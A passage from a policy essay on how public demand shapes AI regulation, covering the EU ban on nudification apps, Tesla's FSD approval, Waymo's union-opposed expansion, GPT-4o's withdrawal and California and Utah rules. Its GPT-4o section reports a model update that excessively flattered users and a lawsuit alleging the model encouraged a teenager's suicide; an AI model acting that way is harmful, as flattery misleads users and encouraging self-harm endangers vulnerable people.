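The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. Around the turn of the year, people on X used Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs and posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia briefly blocked Grok, and the Commission opened an investigation into X. By the spring, both the European Parliament and the national governments wanted a ban. The order of events suggests that the scandal prompted their support, although campaigners and some politicians had wanted action against such apps for years.

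None of the explanations for the postponement fits nudification apps well. Hardly anyone thinks Europe's prosperity depends on them, and large AI companies had little reason to defend a function that embarrassed them. Missing standards were also less of an obstacle, because an inspector needs a standard to judge whether a hiring program is accurate enough, but not to see that an app's whole purpose is to undress strangers. A general image generator that people can misuse this way is a harder case, because someone has to decide which safeguards are good enough.

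The harm, by contrast, was as visible as any missing feature. It met all of Arnold's conditions for public attention: the effects were large and immediate, the victims could recognise themselves as victims, and many of them spoke out. Most AI harms are slower or harder to trace, so the ban is weak evidence that European legislators will act against them. The ban may also have helped legislators pass the whole amendment, because politicians who voted to delay protections for job applicants could point to a new protection for women and children, though this is a guess about their motives.

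The apps have a market, and some users will probably look for ways around the ban, as Italians did when they lost access to ChatGPT, but very few will complain to their member of parliament.

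## AI driving, companion chatbots and AI prescribing

Tesla owners wanted a driver-assistance system that Americans could already use, and so many have written to European road authorities that officials complained. Users of an older ChatGPT model protested its removal just as loudly in 2025 and got it back within days. Demand is easier to observe in these cases than in the disputes over Fable 5 and Siri, because the users organised and officials or the company had to respond.

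### Tesla's appeal to its customers

Tesla long called its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take the wheel. EU rules require advance approval but did not cover everything FSD does, so Tesla sought an exemption through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Under that procedure, one country's authority tests the system and can approve it for its own roads. Other countries can recognise the approval, and all member states then vote on whether to allow the system across the EU.

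Some Tesla enthusiasts lobbied officials without being asked. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described one Swede's campaign to get Stockholm to allow tests of the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, and a city spokeswoman said officials had received many emails and complaints from Tesla fans. That November, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, encouraged customers at the annual shareholder meeting to pressure regulators. On 22 November, the company posted on X that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had committed to approving FSD in February 2026, and asked followers to contact the authority to "express your excitement" and thank it (Newsio, 2025).

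RDW replied that Tesla was due to demonstrate in February that the system met the standards, but that it was not yet clear whether the schedule would hold. It asked people to stop writing because the messages took up its customer service staff's time and would not change the schedule. Jonas DM (2025), the organiser of a petition for FSD, had already thanked signatories in *Full Self-Driving Supervised coming February 2026!* for influencing RDW's decision, although RDW had not yet made one.

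The appeal, like Uber's protest button, made it easy to take part, but it seems mainly to have irritated its targets. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes a Norwegian official who expected to spend a lot of effort answering "misled consumers". A Tesla policy manager apologised to him and admitted that such emails were "usually not helpful for the approval process".

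RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, about two months later than Tesla had announced. Tesla's private dealings with the authority probably mattered more than the emails from its fans. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises correspondence that Reuters obtained. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether tests started that month. In April 2025 Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and said it would not pay without an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest ways the authority could reduce its effort. RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely instead of sending an inspector.

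European carmakers have to pay for these reviews, so an applicant can dispute the cost of each extra check. RDW says contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of assessment and does not compromise its independence. Some discussion of test methods is unavoidable, and the emails do not show that RDW approved a system it thought unsafe. But Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that five experts on regulating such vehicles read the emails for Reuters and found that the conciliatory tone raised concerns about impartiality.

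### What the Dutch approval rested on

RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with FSD had driven in Europe against data from recent Teslas without it. Its own data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

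Outsiders could not check RDW's conclusions in the same way. By May RDW had released none of the research behind the approval, and its general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." In April RDW said FSD was safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it made the weaker claim that FSD was at least as safe.

The distances are also too short to establish whether FSD saves lives. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million kilometres driven, so 1.8 million kilometres would probably include no deaths even if the system were several times as dangerous as an ordinary driver. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD installed, and RDW reported no relevant incidents. This is some evidence against frequent faults but little evidence about fatal ones. RDW only had to show that FSD is as safe as the rules require,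 not that it prevents deaths.

Tesla sent European authorities research suggesting that Full Self-Driving (FSD) reduces crashes. It had too little driving data to compare crash rates, so it counted sudden braking, sharp cornering, honking and similar behaviour instead. Like the surrogate endpoints used in accelerated drug approval, these measures may not predict the outcome that matters. The research also compared Tesla's own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving without it. Claims Journal reports that all seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the work for Reuters said it provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

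In June, Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) described other statistics that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish officials. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. His refusal is defensible if RDW relied on its own tests, as it says it did, but the public cannot confirm this without seeing the tests.

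Tesla conceded more to governments that had not yet approved FSD. The version that the Dutch regulator, RDW, approved let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" to learn that the system could speed at all. Within a week of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, sent RDW a list of concerns, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). In September it asked the EU to reject two speed functions, which it said broke UN and EU rules (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

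France and Germany also pressed for changes. In November RDW approved cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, made it warn inattentive drivers sooner and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Drivers may find some of these changes as annoying as the seat-belt interlock, but they will get them along with a feature they want. On 4 December France said it would vote in favour of authorising the system at EU level (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

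The vote is due on 15 December and needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, counts twelve countries that have recognised the Dutch approval and explains that all the national permissions will lapse after six months if the EU refuses approval. RDW had told the public in 2025 that the Dutch permission would remain valid after a refusal. A refusal would therefore take the system away from tens of thousands of drivers.

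### Driverless taxis and the people who drive

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By February 2026 it was giving more than a million rides a month in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fortune (2026). Politicians elsewhere have been less welcoming to the service.

| Place | What officials considered | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
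| New York State | Driverless taxis outside New York City | Governor withdrew the proposal in February |
| New York City | Waymo's trial of eight cars | Permission expired in March |
| Massachusetts | A provision to legalise driverless ride-hailing | Governor's office dropped it in spring |
| Minneapolis | A rule requiring a person in every such car | Mayor vetoed it, and the council failed to override him in October |
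| Washington, DC | A bill to allow driverless taxis | Failed in committee in November |

Waymo has much better safety evidence than Tesla. Over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, it reported about 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than estimated for human drivers in the same areas. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles passed peer review, but Waymo employees wrote it. The insurer Swiss Re also wrote a study with Waymo, using its own records of claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

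Neither study is fully independent. American companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, so outsiders can check the number of crashes, but they depend more on Waymo for the mileage. The figures for human drivers are less certain because many drivers never report minor collisions. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the American average of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than two fatal accidents over Waymo's 127 million. Cars with a good average record can also have a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong enough that a city that refuses them probably gives up some safety as well as convenience.

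Crash evidence does not explain who got permission. Tesla won approval in a dozen countries with weaker evidence than Waymo, which failed to win approval in New York. One difference is that a Tesla with FSD still has its owner at the wheel and so takes nobody's job, while driverless taxis threaten the jobs of people who already belong to organisations.

When Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew the New York proposal, Waymo said it heard from "thousands of New Yorkers" who had ridden in its cars elsewhere and wanted them at home. The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) reports that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised her decision. Transit workers and other unions had also opposed the plan. SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo had spent about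 $1.8 million on lobbying in the state since 2019, but the company had no local passengers who would lose a service.

Massachusetts is a similar case. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relays a Boston Globe report that the governor's office removed the driverless-car provision from an economic development bill after meeting labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. The union represents more than 70,000 drivers for companies such as Uber. Drivers kept up the pressure, and in October several groups warned legislators about jobs and safety (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

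After a ten-hour hearing with more than 80 witnesses, Charles Allen, the council member behind Washington's autonomous vehicle bill, tried to win over ride-hailing drivers with a new version. It would have given them the right to organise and limited each company to 200 cars (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). The committee killed the bill two days after he presented that version (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Janeese Lewis George, the presumptive next mayor, had already called rushed legalisation irresponsible because of the jobs at risk (post reproduced in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about both job losses and public safety.

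Unions sometimes lose these disputes. In Minneapolis, council members proposed requiring a human monitor in every autonomous car, citing safety and the livelihoods of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The mayor vetoed the proposal, and the veto stood (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

These refusals fit Mancur Olson's account of which groups organise, but they are weak evidence that the public prefers caution, because drivers would have opposed even a perfectly safe taxi. Opinion can also change once people have the service. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for driverless taxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. If opinion shifted similarly in other cities, a regulator would find it easier to refuse Waymo before it arrives than to remove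 it two years later.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were furious. Some missed a tool that suited their writing, while others described losing a friend or partner. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

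OpenAI, like Anthropic when it retreated from the hidden limits on Fable 5, was a company with customers to lose, so its reversal does not show that a regulator would have given way. The episode is better evidence about users. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the better model, and everyone could use it, yet the protesters did not see it as a substitute. A regulator who withdraws a companion chatbot can't assume that people will settle for a rival that performs as well in tests.

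The protest was also a poor guide to whether GPT-4o was good for people. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users excessively. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. The warmth some users loved may have been dangerous to others, and the most attached users may have been the least able to judge whether the model was good for them. But their attachment was real, and suddenly removing a chatbot could harm someone who depends on it, so a regulator should count that harm too.

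At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time the company went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand, because OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying users since August.

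By the second removal, GPT-4o had fewer users, and OpenAI had given them two weeks' notice and made its newer models' personalities easier to adjust. The lawsuits had also made GPT-4o more costly to keep. Nobody can tell from one case which of these mattered most, but a regulator could also give notice and reduce use gradually, at least where the danger is not urgent.

### California's choice for children

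California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025, and on 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. The law he signed, SB 243, requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if users might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

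AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, took a precautionary approach. It would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm, violence or eating disorders. Newsom said he supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a complete ban for minors. He argued that young people needed to learn to use AI safely, and that keeping it from them would not prepare them for a world where it is widespread.

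Newsom's reading of the bill is plausible. A developer can reduce the chance that a chatbot encourages self-harm, but can hardly show that it is incapable of doing so. Supporters could reply that a company unable to meet that standard should not offer the product to children. Newsom weighed a lost benefit against a harm, as a regulator would, but there is little sign that teenagers had pressed him to do so. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed the bill, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. But they could not vote, and technology companies did most of the lobbying against the bill.

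Two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. Parents had sued the company over the deaths and injuries of their children. It first limited teenagers to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took effect on 25 November. The threat of lawsuits had achieved, at one company, much of what the vetoed bill was meant to do, and angry teenagers could blame the company rather than the state.

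SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. That month Steve Padilla, who wrote it, proposed another bill that would ban toys with companion chatbots for four years, when few children yet had them. Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI had proposed a rival one. In January they combined the two into a plan that included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. The prospect of a public vote seems to have made OpenAI more willing to compromise, presumably because it doubted that voters would side with the companies on child safety.

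### Utah's prescriptions and the power to say no

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments.

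The pilot is a form of conditional approval, and it starts where the state can most easily say no. If the AI does badly with its first 100 patients, a physician can stop each bad prescription, and the state can end the pilot with few people affected. Those patients could see a doctor instead, and most topical acne treatments do limited harm if the wrong one is chosen.

But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, there is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none will appear among the first 500. Even if none did, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 60 serious errors among the next 10,000 patients.

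The weekly sample would then have to find what the earlier reviews missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a week, physicians check 50 of them and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. The AI will make two serious errors a week, but the physicians will find one only about every 20 weeks, after about 40 patients have received a seriously wrong prescription. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner. Either way, many more people are likely to be using the AI by the time there is evidence for stopping it.

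Staged permission therefore preserves a regulator's power to refuse at first but can weaken it later, because supervision relaxes as reliance grows. A limit on the number of vehicles, like the Washington bill's 200 cars per company, would help if the state raised it only as the evidence improved. RDW took a comparable step when it required Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly, although it did not limit how many owners could use the system.

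Regulators can also refuse more easily when a permission has an expiry date. Utah's 2024 AI law allowed the state to relax rules for a company for twelve months, with one possible extension, so officials have to decide again whether to continue. New York City's trial of driverless cars ended when its term expired. Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, notes that supporters of the technology attacked the mayor and the governor, but no passengers lost a ride, because Waymo had never had permission to sell driverless rides there.

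California withdrew permission for a driverless taxi service that people were already using. In August 2023 it let Waymo and its rival Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, after both had passed through earlier stages of testing. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. Cruise never resumed the service, and its passengers mounted no lasting protest. They could still call a Waymo or a taxi with a driver, and the state could cite a visible injury. If a regulator had found the same hidden defect in every company's cars, it would have had no such injury to cite, and passengers would have had no other driverless service to use.
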